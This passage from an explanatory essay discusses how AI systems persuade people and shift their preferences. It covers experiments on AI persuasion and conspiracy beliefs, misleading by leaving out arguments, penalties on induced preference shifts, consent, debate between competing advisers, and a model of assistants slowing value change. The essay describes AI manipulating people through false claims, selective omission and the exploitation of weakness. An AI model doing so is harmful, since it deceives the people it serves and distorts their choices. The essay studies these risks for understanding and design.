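An effect can also be much smaller outside a study, because most people won't spend 14 minutes arguing with a campaign's chatbot unless someone pays them. If 2 per cent of voters do so unpaid and each moves by 12.9 points, the average shift across all voters is 0.26 points. If only 1.9 of the 12.9 points last until the election, the average shift falls to 0.04 points, and rival campaigns could cancel that out.

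This calculation applies better to a campaign's chatbot than to an assistant that someone consults every day for years. Nobody has tested whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect. The experiments show that AI can shift opinions more than skilled people can in the same conversation. But those were opinions on particular policies, and a person can change her mind about a tax without changing what she wants from life, so the experiments don't show that AI can change anyone's values.

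### Reasons and manipulation

An AI can change someone's mind without wronging her. If Dana wants a medicine and her AI correctly tells her that it is dangerous, she has reason to be grateful. Manipulation uses falsehoods, hides what matters, or exploits a weakness such as loneliness. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the AI would still have told Dana what it knew if the evidence had favored the medicine.

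Thomas Costello and colleagues found in 2024 that talking to an AI that used facts to argue against a conspiracy theory reduced people's belief in it by about 20 per cent on average, and the change lasted at least two months. In 2026 they found that AI could also talk people into conspiracy theories through the same kind of conversation.

Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that people are poor at telling a persuader's true claims from false ones. People changed their minds more when the persuader made more checkable claims, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. How strongly participants felt that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false. Someone persuaded by true statements in such a conversation was therefore lucky, because she might have accepted false ones just as readily.

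An AI can mislead people without saying anything false by leaving out arguments. If there are 40 good arguments for a policy and 40 against, it can present only the 40 for the side it prefers. An honesty rule that only covers false claims wouldn't prevent this, so developers would also need to test whether a model gives the strongest considerations on both sides when nobody has asked it to argue for one side.

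### Possible remedies

The simplest safeguard is to judge the AI by what people wanted before it began to influence them. This works for Dana, because her present self rejects the videos. It fails for Derek, an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and his AI could motivate him to become one. He would hate the life once he had it, but an AI that followed only his original ambition would keep him at it. A therapy chatbot could similarly harm a patient by holding him to the unhealthy beliefs he had when he first came for help.

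Developers could instead penalise an AI for changing people's wants. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried this with simulated users. They scored each recommender on how well it satisfied the users' current wants, their original wants, and the wants they would have developed from random recommendations, which stood in for having no recommender.

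| Score according to | System without the penalty | System with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Users' wants at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users' original wants | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Wants they would have developed with random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The system without the penalty looks better if one only asks users whether they are happy now, but it scored slightly below zero when judged by what they originally wanted. Adding the penalty reduced users' satisfaction at the time by about 30 per cent and greatly improved both other scores. However, the researchers had built the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and with real people they would have to infer wants from clicks. The penalty also treats all departures from the baseline alike, so it would discourage a system from introducing someone to music she comes to love.

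*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes that developers measure how AI affects the way preferences form over time, and then decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. Measuring is useful whatever they decide, since a developer can't correct a shift it hasn't noticed. For example, a developer could compare its users with similar people who don't use the system, as long as there are enough of them.

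Asking for consent would let people accept good changes to what they want and refuse bad ones. The AI would have to ask before influencing them, because otherwise its influence could be the reason they agree. Even then, it can be unclear whether a person's earlier or current wishes should count. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it for fast food. The AI must either override her current request or make her earlier instruction useless. She could reduce the problem by setting an end date for the instruction or requiring a day's wait before any change to it takes effect.

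Consent works least well for the biggest changes. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences, such as having a child, change people so much that they can't know beforehand what the experience will be like or what they will care about afterward. The strictest rule in the table of eight requires every self the person might become to prefer the AI's plan to no help, so it doesn't rely on one self's consent. It would protect Bob, but it would also stop the trainer from nudging Diana.

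People could also consult several competing AI advisers, so that each exposes what the others leave out. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test this, but other research gives it some support. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two AI models argue for different answers to questions about a story that the human judges hadn't read. The judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without the debate.

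Those questions had correct answers, and the judges could see which quotations from the story were genuine, but Dana can't look up whether she should want a quiet life or a political one. If the number of claims matters more than their truth, a faster adviser may beat a more honest one. Competing advisers may also share a bias, because companies that all depend on users' approval have a reason to tell people what they like to hear. Hackenburg and colleagues add that if everyone has access to the same persuasive models, power may go to the developers, who decide which positions those models argue for. Competition would protect people best if the advisers had different owners and earned nothing from the user's choice.

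### Freezing today's values

A policy of having AI serve people's present wants and never change them would, in the past, have preserved a great deal that people now regret, even though it looks like the safest policy. Gallup found that 4 per cent of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people in 1958, and 94 per cent did in 2021. An AI that treated every departure from the views of 1958 as damage would have counted this change as one of its worst failures.

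*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, models how personal assistants could slow such changes without anyone intending it. Each assistant keeps a record of its user's values and, by acting on that record, pulls her back towards it. Leaving out random changes and the influence of other people, the model becomes

yearly change in V = α · (M − V) + w · (E − V)

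yearly change in M = λ · (V − M)

V stands for the user's values, M for the assistant's record of them, and E for the values that would suit her circumstances. The assistant's pull has strength α, she learns from experience at rate w, and the assistant updates its record at rate λ. If E moves steadily by v a year, her values end up trailing it by

lag = (v / w) · (1 + α / λ)

Suppose v is 1 and w is 0.5. Without an assistant, she trails by 2. With an assistant whose pull is 0.2 and whose record updates at a rate of 0.1, she trails by 6. She may not notice, because the assistant still agrees with her fairly well and so she keeps trusting it. The researchers call this a trust trap.

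The model assumes that some set of values suits each set of circumstances, which is doubtful as a description of moral progress. Fitting in well with a dictatorship isn't a virtue, and the researchers say that resisting social change can be a moral duty. But the model does show that an assistant can hold people back even when it is only trying to reflect their values.

Faster updating reduces the lag. If the assistant's record updates at a rate of 0.5, Dana trails by only 2.8. But a fast-updating assistant also accepts any change it caused. If it has talked Dana into loving quarrelsome videos, it will soon record that she values them. Developers therefore need to let people's values change through experience and argument with one another, while limiting changes the AI causes to make them easier to satisfy. This gets harder as more of people's experience and argument passes through AI.
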